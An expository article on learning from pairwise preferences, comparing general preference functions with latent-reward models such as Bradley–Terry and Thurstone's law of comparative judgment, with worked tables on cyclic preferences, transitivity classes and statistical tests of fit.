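# Learning from pairwise preferences without a latent reward

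## What is a preference function, and how does it differ from a reward?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which the training data are comparisons. A judge picks one of two options, and from many such picks a program learns to predict further picks or to make good choices itself. Psychologists were already working with such comparisons in the 1920s, and people have since used the same statistics to rank chess players, tennis players and language models. Comparisons are practical because people can usually tell which of two essays is better before they can agree on what a score of seven out of ten means.

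A preference function gives, for each situation and each pair of options, the probability that a judge prefers one option to the other. A learner can estimate it directly, without assuming that any scores could have produced these probabilities. Most methods instead assume that every option has a hidden score, called the latent reward, and treat each comparison as a noisy indication of which option has the higher score.

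### One label, two actions

A single record holds a context x, two actions a and b, and a binary label y. The context is whatever the learner sees before choosing, and the actions are the things it could choose. For a language model these are the prompt and two candidate responses. The label is 1 if the judge prefers a and 0 if the judge prefers b. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, treat the label as the toss of a biased coin, whose bias depends on the context and on both actions. The preference function is that bias:

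f(x, a, b) = the probability that y = 1, given x, a and b.

Most of their paper puts a reward behind the coin. An appendix takes the reward away and defines preference functions by the complement rule:

f(x, a, b) + f(x, b, a) = 1.

If a beats b seven times in ten, then b beats a three times in ten. Comparing a with itself gives 2f(x, a, a) = 1, so f(x, a, a) = 1/2. The definition puts no other restriction on f, but Das and colleagues assume that, under the true f, every context has an action that wins at least half the time against each of the others. When a context has finitely many actions, the probabilities form a preference matrix, where each cell holds the row action's chance of beating the column action. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) states the rule as a requirement that the matrix and its transpose sum to a matrix of ones. Each diagonal entry is therefore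 1/2, and the entries above the diagonal determine those below it.

The complement rule constrains how one collects the labels. Suppose a judge who cannot tell two replies apart picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. Then a beats b with probability 0.6 when a comes first, b beats a with probability 0.6 when b comes first, and the two probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Showing each pair equally often in both orders fixes this, because a then wins half the time overall. Thurstone's *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* already specifies this kind of counterbalancing. The experimenter must also either forbid ties or count each one as half a win for each reply.

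Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, arrive at the same function by starting from the data. They consider a distribution of records, each with a context, a winner and a loser, and ask what preference information it holds. Among the records that compare a with b in context x, f(x, a, b) is the share that a won. This holds whether the labels came from people or an AI labeller, and whether or not underlying scores produced them. The share is undefined for a pair that is never compared, so a learner needs a further assumption to make a prediction for that pair.

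### An inconsistent judge or a divided population

A value such as f(x, a, b) = 2/3 can describe one person whose choice between a and b varies, or a group of people who each choose consistently but disagree with each other.

Both readings date from the beginnings of the subject. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started with one observer who gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. Ideally, according to *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, that observer judges every pair several hundred times. Few people will sit through this, so Thurstone's "Case II" instead uses a group in which each member judges each pair once. He thought this substitution was probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting or English composition. For practical purposes he accepted it there too, unless the group was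 "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

With language models, that exception may well be the normal case. In many of the settings where annotators work, ideas of correct behaviour differ across backgrounds and cultures, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats language model training as a kind of voting. They define the preference probability over a population from the start, as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and train language models directly on these probabilities.

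Asking the same judge twice can help show whether f reflects individual judges wavering or different judges holding firm but opposing preferences. Suppose f is 2/3 and a judge's answers on separate occasions are independent. If every judge chooses a with probability 2/3, two answers from one judge agree with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If two thirds of the judges firmly prefer a and the rest firmly prefer b, the two answers always agree. A dataset with only one answer per judge would look the same in both cases.

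Halpern and colleagues note that when f = 1/2, a single comparison from each annotator cannot distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one split evenly between strong and opposite preferences. Either response is acceptable to the indifferent population, but any fixed response gives half of the split population the answer they like less. The survey also reports that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify which types of annotator the population contains and in what proportions.

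Real labels probably mix the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, rater expertise and disagreement about values among the factors that affect them. The definition of f is the same for any mixture, which is convenient for the learner but means that you can't tell from the value of f what produced it.

### The usual route through a reward

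Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train language models on comparisons, relies on a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two phases, which can alternate. In the first, the developer fits a function r(x, a) so that differences in reward predict the labels, typically with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a beats b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a))). In the second, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the rule by which the model responds to a prompt, so that its responses earn a high reward on average. With language models, the developer normally subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. Learning a reward first is useful because fitting it is ordinary supervised learning, the developer can test the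 reward model by itself, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use it to train the policy.

A reward function takes one action and returns a number on a scale shared by all actions in a context, while a preference function takes two actions and returns the probability that the first is preferred to the second. An increasing link function F turns a difference in rewards into a probability, so any reward function r gives a preference function f(x, a, b) = F(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). Bradley–Terry is the case where F is the logistic curve. Only some preference functions can be converted back into rewards.

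The reward approach also leans towards one of the two readings, that of a noisy judge. Kaufmann and colleagues explain the Bradley–Terry formula this way, and Halpern and colleagues object that in practice this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as errors around a shared truth. The formula does not require that interpretation, since a population's vote shares might also obey it. But if they do not, fitting a reward still forces the conflicting judgments into one ranking.

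### Counting the free numbers

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, count parameters to show how much less scores can express than a general preference function. In a context with K actions, a general preference function can assign any probability to each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The complement rule then determines the probabilities for the reversed pairs, and the diagonal is fixed. Once the link is fixed, K scores provide only K − 1 free parameters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves their differences unchanged.

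With two actions, both counts are 1, and a score can match any preference strictly between 0 and 1. With three actions the counts are 3 and 2, with ten they are 45 and 9, and with a hundred they are 4,950 and 99. The counts measure how many separate facts about one context a preference model might have to get right. They don't measure how large the model has to be, because a neural network shares its parameters across prompts and responses.

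Bradley–Terry has fewer parameters than a general preference function because it predicts some preferences from others. Suppose A beats B with probability 2/3 and B beats C with probability 2/3. Each of these is odds of 2 to 1, and Bradley–Terry multiplies them, so A must beat C with odds of 4 to 1, or probability 4/5. A general preference function allows any probability for A against C, including values below 1/2, so A and C have to be compared directly. Bradley–Terry therefore saves many comparisons if the preferences really do come from scores, but if they don't, it makes confident predictions that may be wrong.

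### Two small tables

Three actions are enough to show most of what can happen. Each entry in the two tables below is the probability that the row action beats the column action in a single context.

The ordered table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The cyclic table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
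| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the ordered table, the majorities are consistent with the ranking A, B, C, but their sizes are odd. A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by a wide margin. A divided population can naturally produce these numbers. Suppose 50% of people rank the actions A, B, C, 5% rank them A, C, B, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Then 55% put A first and the other 45% put it last, while 95% prefer B to C. A might be a blunt answer that people either love or hate, with B and C a good and a poor version of something safer. Whether any scores could reproduce the sizes of the majorities, as well as their order, is a separate question.

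No reward function can produce the cyclic table. The link function is increasing, and the complement rule gives F(0) = 1/2, so one action beats another with probability above 1/2 exactly when its score is higher. Matching the table would therefore require r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which would make r(A) greater than itself. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives this argument for Bradley–Terry, and it works for every increasing link. Under Bradley–Terry, a probability of 2/3 means a score gap of ln 2, about 0.69. The three gaps from A to B to C and back to A would add up to about 2.08, but for any set of scores they must sum to zero. Neither more data nor a larger reward model would help, as long as the model gives each action one number.

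It would be natural to suspect that somebody in the cyclic table is confused. Nobody has to be. Take three voters, each with a perfectly consistent ranking. From best to worst, voter 1 ranks the actions A, B, C; voter 2 ranks them B, C, A; and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B.

A group's preferences can fit no single reward function even when each member has one. Suppose voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The probabilities that a randomly drawn voter prefers one option to another are the entries of the cyclic table. This is the paradox of voting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* credits to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Munos and colleagues build the same example from scores. Each of their three imaginary people has a fixed numerical score for each of three responses, and therefore a reward function,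 but the probabilities that a randomly drawn person prefers one response to another still form a cycle.

A different population can produce the same table. In another example from Munos and colleagues, with the actions relabelled to match, a third of the people always prefer A to B, a third B to C, and a third C to A, and everyone tosses a coin for the two pairs they have no view on. The favoured action in each pair then wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. A single judge could also produce the table by using a different criterion each day and rotating through the three voters' rankings. So the two readings are as hard to tell apart from a whole table as from a single number.

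The example of three invented voters does not show how often cycles occur among real judges. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls transitivity unlikely when many raters' preferences are pooled, but that is an empirical claim, and the example is not evidence for it.

Without a score to maximise, "the best action" needs a new definition. The oldest candidate is the Condorcet winner, an action that beats every other action with probability above 1/2, or at least 1/2 in the weak version. In the ordered table the Condorcet winner is A, even though B has a higher Borda score, which is the average probability of beating the other actions (0.70 for B and 0.55 for A). The cyclic table has no Condorcet winner of either kind, because every action loses to one of the others with probability 2/3.

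## How are the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models related?

The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models are the two standard ways to turn hidden scores into preference probabilities. The simplest version of Thurstone's model uses the normal curve to convert a score difference into a probability, while Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve. The models are otherwise the same, and their predictions are so close that they are seldom distinguishable with ordinary comparison data. Thurstone started from a theory of perception, while Bradley–Terry began as a way to rate chess players.

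### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone supposed in 1927 that an item evokes a slightly different value each time someone inspects it. The same sample of handwriting may look a little better to a teacher today than it did yesterday. Call the value that item a evokes Ua, its mean μa and its standard deviation σa. The observer prefers a to b whenever Ua comes out higher than Ub. If the two values are jointly Gaussian, their difference is Gaussian too, with mean μa − μb, and this gives the law of comparative judgment:

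P(a over b) = Φ((μa − μb) / sd(Ua − Ub)).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, so Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. The standard deviation of the difference is √(σa² + σb² − 2ρσaσb), where ρ is the correlation between the two values.

The probability that a beats b depends on the standard deviations of their values as well as the means. Suppose a's mean is 1 higher than b's and the values are uncorrelated. If both standard deviations are 1, a beats b with probability Φ(1/√2), about 0.76. If b's standard deviation is 3 instead, the probability drops to Φ(1/√10), about 0.62, because b's value is now often far above or below its mean.

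Thurstone did not consider the normal distribution an assumption for a single observer, because he defined the scale himself and could space it so that one item's values were normally distributed. An experiment can still test whether the same spacing makes the other items' values normal.

In its full form the law has too many unknowns to be usable. If every pair can have its own correlation, each observed proportion brings a new unknown with it, and the equations never catch up. Thurstone therefore listed five cases, which mostly add assumptions as they go:

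| Case | Who judges | Correlations | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | one observer, many times per pair | equal for all pairs | free |
| II | a group, once per pair | equal for all pairs | free |
| III | either | zero | free |
| IV | either | zero | nearly equal |
| V | either | zero | equal |

Case I needs at least five items. If one item's mean and standard deviation set the zero and unit of the scale, five items leave nine unknowns (four means, four standard deviations and one correlation) and give ten observed proportions, one for each pair.

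In Case III, Thurstone sets the correlation to zero, but he gives two reasons why it might not be. A reader in a generous mood will think better of both samples, which raises the correlation, while a reader who has just admired one sample may think less of the other by contrast, which lowers it. He expected the contrast effect to be slight for complicated things like handwriting and stronger for lifted weights and shades of grey.

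Case V also assumes equal standard deviations, so sd(Ua − Ub) is σ√2 for every pair. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that the correlations only need to be equal, not zero. A shared correlation ρ changes sd(Ua − Ub) to σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which is still the same for every pair, so the method works unchanged.

Thurstone's law is a score model with a single link function only when its denominator is constant. In Case V, dividing every mean by the common denominator gives a score r, and P(a over b) = Φ(r(a) − r(b)). This does not work in Case III. Let a, b and c have means 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations 3, 1 and 1. Then a beats b with probability 0.62, b beats c with probability 0.76, and a beats c with probability 0.74. So a beats b more often than not but does worse than b against c. This cannot happen with a single increasing link, because the action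 with the higher score must do better against every opponent.

Thurstone considered Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that nobody should assume equal dispersions without an experimental test. He used it in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. His later paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V. Today "the Thurstone model" usually means Case V.

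### Bradley–Terry from strengths

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry formula in 1929, in a paper on chess whose English translation is *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001). In the tournaments he describes, each player meets every other equally often, and the number of games won determines the ranking. A model of playing strength can also rank players who have faced different opponents. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years, until papers by Mosteller and by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry revived it. Bradley and Terry found the formula independently in 1952, and it was named after them.

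Give each action a positive strength s, and suppose that the odds of a beating b are s(a) to s(b). The two probabilities have to add up to 1, so

P(a over b) = s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)).

It works like a raffle in which each action holds tickets in proportion to its strength. Doubling everybody's tickets changes nothing, so only the ratios of strengths have any meaning. To get scores, take logarithms. With r(a) = ln s(a), dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by s(a) gives

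P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

which is the logistic function of the score difference. Bradley and Terry recommended this step themselves. In a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes, they advise basing any discussion of differences on the logarithms, because those lie on a linear scale.

There is nothing random inside the actions in this derivation. The strengths are fixed, and all the chance is in the contest between them.

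### Bradley–Terry from noise

Thurstone's approach also yields the Bradley–Terry model if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead. Each action has a random value U = r + G, where the noise terms G are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, so the probability that G is below g is exp(−e^(−g)). This distribution has a longer tail on the high side and describes the largest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood in a year.

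To find the chance that a wins, suppose first that Ua takes the value u. Then b loses if Ub is below u, which has probability exp(−s(b)e^(−u)), where s(b) = e^(r(b)). The density of Ua at u is s(a)e^(−u) exp(−s(a)e^(−u)). Multiplying the two and substituting t = e^(−u) turns the integral over all u into

∫ s(a) exp(−(s(a) + s(b))t) dt, for t from 0 to ∞,

and this equals s(a)/(s(a) + s(b)). The difference between two independent Gumbel draws therefore follows a logistic distribution, just as the difference between two Gaussian draws follows a Gaussian one.

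Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect this derivation and more than a dozen others. In one of them, a and b get exponential draws with means s(a) and s(b), and the larger draw wins. This is equivalent to the Gumbel derivation, because the logarithm of an exponential draw with mean s is ln s plus negated Gumbel noise, and negating both noise terms doesn't change the distribution of their difference.

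A psychological argument from 1967 gives a reason to prefer one noise distribution to the other. Suppose a sensation combines a large number of small, independent stimuli. If it is their average, it will be close to Gaussian, which leads to the Thurstone model. If it is the strongest of them, it will be close to Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus, which leads to Bradley–Terry. It is hard to say which description better fits a judge reading two essays, if either does. Comparisons alone can't settle the question, because the data on a pair depend only on the difference between the two values, and several noise distributions give that difference the same distribution.

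### One family of restrictions on f

Both models are therefore special cases of the formula f(x, a, b) = F(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where the link F is Φ for Thurstone's Case V and the logistic function for Bradley–Terry. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) calls all models of this form "parameter-based" and requires only that F never decreases and that F(t) + F(−t) = 1, which is the complement rule. The scores in one context don't restrict those in another.

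A generalized Thurstone model is a member of this family whose link comes from independent noise with the same distribution for every action. *Parameter Estimation for Generalized Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2016) gives Gaussian, Gumbel, Laplace and uniform noise as examples. With uniform noise on an interval of width w, an action whose score is higher by more than w always wins, whereas Gaussian noise (Thurstone) and Gumbel noise (Bradley–Terry) leave every action some chance of beating any other, however far behind its score is.

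Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the assumptions behind the formula when the context is a prompt and the actions are responses. Each response has a fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. A given annotator's choice is deterministic, so the only randomness is in which annotator is selected. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, f is Bradley–Terry. If the distribution is standard normal, f is Thurstone's Case V.

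The differences can't all be independent of each other. An annotator's bias between a and c is the bias between a and b plus the bias between b and c, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Sun and colleagues avoid the contradiction by giving each response an independent Gumbel bias with the same scale. This makes the annotator rather unrealistic, because how much they like one blunt answer doesn't help predict how much they will like another.

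### The test on three actions

Three actions are the smallest number that can contradict either model.

Take one context and three actions whose probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds ln(f/(1 − f)) of each pair equals the score difference, and score differences add up. So the log-odds of a over b plus the log-odds of b over c must equal the log-odds of a over c. Under Case V the same holds for the probits, where the probit of a probability p is the number z with Φ(z) = p:

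- Bradley–Terry: logit f(x, a, b) + logit f(x, b, c) = logit f(x, a, c)
- Thurstone Case V: probit f(x, a, b) + probit f(x, b, c) = probit f(x, a, c)

Each condition is sufficient as well as necessary. To build the Bradley–Terry scores, set r(c) = 0 and let r(a) and r(b) be the log-odds of a and b against c. By the equation, r(a) − r(b) then gives the right probability for a against b. With K actions, we can fix one as c and check only the triples that contain it. That makes (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 equations, or 36 for ten actions, which is the difference between the 45 free probabilities and the 9 free scores.

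The Bradley–Terry equation has another form, which Hamilton and colleagues call the product rule. If each pair is compared once, the chance that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a must equal the chance of the loop in the opposite direction. Under Bradley–Terry, such loops can occur by luck in a small sample, but neither direction can be more likely than the other.

The ordered table, in which A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with 0.95 and A beats C with 0.55, fails both tests. From the first two probabilities, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C with probability 0.959, and Case V predicts 0.962. Both predictions are too high by about 0.41, but they differ by only 0.003.

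### Why the two are hard to tell apart

Suppose a beats b with probability 0.7 and b beats c with probability 0.7. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds are 7 to 3 each time, so the odds of a over c are 49 to 9, a probability of 49/58, or about 0.845. Under Case V, each probit is about 0.524, their sum is about 1.049, and Φ(1.049) is about 0.853. The next table gives the results for other probabilities.

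| a over b, and b over c | a over c under Bradley–Terry | a over c under Thurstone Case V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.954 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999998 |

In the 0.7 example, the two models' predictions differ by 0.008. Even if you knew the first two probabilities exactly, you would need about 8,000 comparisons of a with c for that difference to be twice the standard error. In practice you would have to estimate all three probabilities, which takes more comparisons.

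This is because the two curves have almost the same shape. If you rescale the logistic curve's horizontal axis by a factor of about 1.7, it stays within 0.01 of the normal curve everywhere. The factor can't be estimated from the data, because the scores have no fixed unit and rescaling them absorbs it. The remaining difference is in the tails. In the last row of the table, c should beat a about once in 9,800 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 600,000 under Case V, but few datasets contain enough lopsided comparisons to measure either rate.

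A review by Hamilton and colleagues, drawing on studies from 1967 and 1992, says that the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models usually fit data very similarly, so convenience is a reasonable ground for choosing between them. They recount that Hamilton gave a vague answer about simplicity when someone at a sports statistics conference asked him why anyone would choose Bradley–Terry over Thurstone.

Bradley–Terry has a convenient property that Case V lacks. Once you know how many times each pair met, the total number of wins for each action contains all the information in the data about the scores (the totals are a sufficient statistic). Hamilton and colleagues show that this property alone implies the Bradley–Terry formula. It also means that the fitted scores don't depend on the direction of a loop. If a record contains one win each for a over b, b over c and c over a, reversing all three results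 leaves each action's total unchanged, so the fitted scores stay the same.

Vojnovic and Yun object that the choice of noise can matter more than such comparisons suggest, because it affects how accurately one can estimate the scores. Their strongest examples come from judges who pick a favourite from a longer list. For the popular models, the estimation error hardly depends on the length of the list once the list has three or more items, while for some other noise distributions it falls with the square of the length. This is a good reason to consider the noise when collecting choices from long lists, but it helps little in distinguishing Thurstone from Bradley–Terry using pairs.

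### Drawing winners and losers separately

In February 2026, Pukdee and colleagues gave another derivation of Bradley–Terry, based on how a dataset is generated, that uses neither strengths nor noisy utilities. Suppose that for each context x, one process draws the winning response from a distribution p₊ and another independently draws the losing response from a distribution p₋. For example, a developer might take every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one.

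Their theorem has two directions. First, if winners and losers are independent given the context, then the preference function of the data is Bradley–Terry, with score

r(x, a) = ln(p₊(a | x) / p₋(a | x)).

If a dataset's preference function is Bradley–Terry, then some distribution with independent winners and losers has the same preference function. The winners and losers in the dataset itself need not be independent.

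The first direction takes one line to check. Among records that contain both a and b, a is the winner in proportion to p₊(a)p₋(b), and b is the winner in proportion to p₊(b)p₋(a). The odds of a over b are therefore p₊(a)/p₋(a) divided by p₊(b)/p₋(b), which is a ratio of two strengths. Say the strong model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weak model with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The strengths are 3, 1 and 0.2, so A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, B beats C at 5 to 1, and A beats C at 15 to 1, as the product rule demands. (All the probabilities must be positive here, or some scores would be infinite.)

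Most Bradley–Terry data do not have independent winners and losers, and the second direction does not imply that they do. If an experimenter always shows judges two different responses, then knowing that a won tells you that a did not lose, so winner and loser are dependent even when the judges follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. We can construct the matching independent distribution by drawing losers uniformly from the K actions and winners in proportion to their strengths. This distribution has the same f, but it sometimes pairs an action with itself, and it compares pairs with different frequencies than the experiment does.

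The theorem makes Bradley–Terry seem safer for some synthetic datasets but has little bearing on human judgment. If a developer labels the strong model's response as the winner without asking anyone, the data follow Bradley–Terry by construction. The score then measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one. People's preferences among the responses could be cyclic, and the data would not show it.

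### Do real comparisons fit?

Chi-squared tests of Case V date to the 1950s, but a general theory of how much data such a test needs is recent. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) test whether a set of comparisons could have come from scores with a given link F. They split the data in two, fit the scores to the first half by maximum likelihood, and use those scores to predict every pair's probability. They then use the second half to estimate the squared distance between the true probabilities and the predictions, and reject the model if the distance is larger than chance would explain.

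A model's misfit is the root-mean-square distance between the true probabilities and the closest ones the model can produce. When every pair of n items is compared k times, the smallest misfit that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Halving it takes four times as many comparisons per pair, or four times as many items.

Makur and Singh then applied the test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, which rates language models by having people compare the responses of two models at a time. They took the n models with the most data, for n from 5 to 21, and repeated the test over many random splits. For both Thurstone and Bradley–Terry, the test statistic exceeded the rejection threshold in only about 10% of the splits when n was small, but in around 60% with 21 models. They suggest that groups of about nine models can share a rating scale without much harm.

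I would not read the second figure as proof that people's preferences lack scores, and there are two specific reasons for caution.

 

A generalized Thurstone model gives the same probability whichever response comes first. Makur and Singh kept track of the order, so a bias towards the first response would also count as misfit. The leaderboard also pools many prompts. Even if each prompt had its own Bradley–Terry scores, averaging the resulting probabilities would not generally give a Bradley–Terry model, for the same reason that voters who each have a consistent ranking can together produce a cycle.

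*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) tests the same kind of additivity for comparisons with a numerical outcome instead of a win or a loss. The test fits one score per item and adds up the squared differences between the average observed outcomes and the fitted score gaps. It rejected additive scores in all nine NBA seasons examined, each with 30 teams. The p-value was 0.045 in one season and below 0.001 in the other eight. The test assumes that the errors all follow one distribution around fixed averages, so home advantage or a change in a team's form could contribute to the result.

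Singh and Davidov call any failure of additivity "cyclical", meaning that a triple's three average differences, taken round the loop, do not sum to zero. The term can mislead, because this can happen even when the majorities follow a clear ranking. In the ordered table, for example, the log-odds round the loop do not sum to zero, although A beats both of the others. A Condorcet winner may therefore exist even when a score model is rejected.

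Checking only for loops in majority preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, is also a weak test of additivity. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and two non-additive triples. A test from 1940 that counts such loops detected the non-additivity in 8% of runs, while their own test detected it in 82%.

This kind of test works only if the comparisons form loops. If judges compare a with b and b with c but never a with c, you can always choose scores that match both results exactly. Singh and Davidov prove that their statistic is then zero, whatever the true preferences are. Datasets for training language models are usually even sparser. Sun and colleagues point out that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared with only one other, once. For such isolated pairs, you can choose scores that exactly match any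 preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. To test additivity within a prompt, a developer would have to collect at least three responses and have judges compare every pair repeatedly.

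## Which preference functions can be written as scores?

Scores can fail to represent a set of preferences in two ways. They may be unable to put every majority winner above the loser, or they may do so without reproducing the probabilities. In the ordered table, A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with 0.95 and A beats C with 0.55, so the scores 3, 2 and 1 agree with all three majorities. But no increasing link can turn any scores into those probabilities, because A would need a higher score than B and would then have to beat C more often than B does. In the cyclic table, no scores agree with all the majorities.

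### Matching the majorities

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward satisfy r(a) > r(b) whenever a beats b with probability above 1/2. The size of the majority doesn't matter, and there is no link function. They prove that if a context has finitely many actions and no ties, such a reward exists exactly when the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, meaning a loop of actions in which each beats the next by a majority.

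A cycle rules out a reward for the same reason as in the cyclic table. Conversely, suppose there is no cycle, and let r(a) be the number of actions that a beats. We need to show that r(a) > r(b) whenever a beats b. Suppose a beats b, and take any action c that b beats. If c beat a, the three would form a cycle, so a must beat c. Hence a beats b and everything that b beats, so r(a) is at least r(b) + 1.

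The second half of the proof only assumes that there are no three-action cycles. If there are none, a reward exists, which rules out longer cycles too. Counting wins is a quick way to check for cycles, since K actions have none exactly when their win counts are all different, running from K − 1 down to 0. The counts are 2, 1 and 0 in the ordered table and 1, 1 and 1 in the cyclic one.

When ties are allowed, checking every set of three actions for cycles is not enough. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, while a ties with c and b ties with d. No three of these actions form a cycle, but all four do. The theorem still holds with ties as long as tied actions may have different scores. If they must have equal scores, some preferences without cycles can't be written as scores. For example, if instead a beats b and both tie with c, the ties would force a and b to have the same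 score. Liu and colleagues point out that an odd number of annotators with strict rankings can't produce a tie.

The set of actions also has to be finite. Suppose someone ranks the points of a square by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. This ranking has no cycles, but no real-valued score can reproduce it. Language models with a length limit have finitely many possible responses, so the problem doesn't arise for them.

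A reward that matches the majorities doesn't measure how large they are. For example, rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 match the same majorities. The ranking is enough to pick a single best action, but RLHF also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, because it averages the reward over responses and weighs it against a penalty.

### From one fixed curve to no restriction

Whether scores can match the probabilities as well depends on how the preferences within each triple of actions fit together. Suppose a beats b and b beats c, each with probability at least 1/2. Three conditions, in decreasing order of strictness, limit how often a can beat c:

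- Strong stochastic transitivity: at least as often as the larger of the two probabilities.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: at least as often as the smaller of the two.
- Weak stochastic transitivity: at least half the time.

Rastogi and colleagues arrange these conditions and the score models in one nested hierarchy. Each row of the next table allows everything the rows above it allow. The triples in the last column give the probabilities of A over B, B over C and A over C.

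| Class | Formula for f(x, a, b) | Example that the row above excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, Thurstone Case V | F(r(a) − r(b)), with F the logistic or the normal curve | |
| Any common link | F(r(a) − r(b)), with any increasing F | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Strong transitivity | F(r(a), r(b)), increasing in r(a) and decreasing in r(b) | four cars (below) |
| Moderate transitivity | F((u(a) − u(b))/d(a, b)), with d a metric | 0.55, 0.95, 0.56 |
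| Weak transitivity | the same, but d need not satisfy the triangle inequality | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 |
| No restriction | any f with f(x, a, b) + f(x, b, a) = 1 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 |

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) proves the equivalences for moderate and weak transitivity on a finite set of actions, and credits the equivalence for strong transitivity to a 1969 paper by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo. The equivalence for strong transitivity assumes probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. It also needs a strict form of the condition, in which, if a beats b and b beats c more than half the time each, a beats c strictly more often than a beats b and strictly more often than b beats c.

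The first two rows of the table differ only slightly. If A is preferred to B with probability 0.7, and B to C with probability 0.7, then Bradley–Terry and Case V both predict that A is preferred to C with probability about 0.85, so neither allows 0.9. Another increasing link function can allow it, by giving 0.7 for a score gap of 1 and 0.9 for a gap of 2.

The next step needs four actions. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes buyers comparing cars, and the numbers below are slightly smoothed from that example. Each entry is the probability that the row's car beats the column's.

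| | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Car 2 | | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Car 3 | | | 0.62 |

The table is strongly transitive because its entries rise along each row and fall down each column, but no common link can produce it. Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, so r(1) − r(2) must be greater than r(3) − r(4). Car 2 beats car 4 more often than car 1 beats car 3, so r(2) − r(4) must be greater than r(1) − r(3). Adding the two inequalities gives r(1) − r(4) > r(1) − r(4), which is impossible. According to He and Natenzon, a 2015 theorem shows that contradictions of this general kind are the only obstacle to a common link, provided all the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1.

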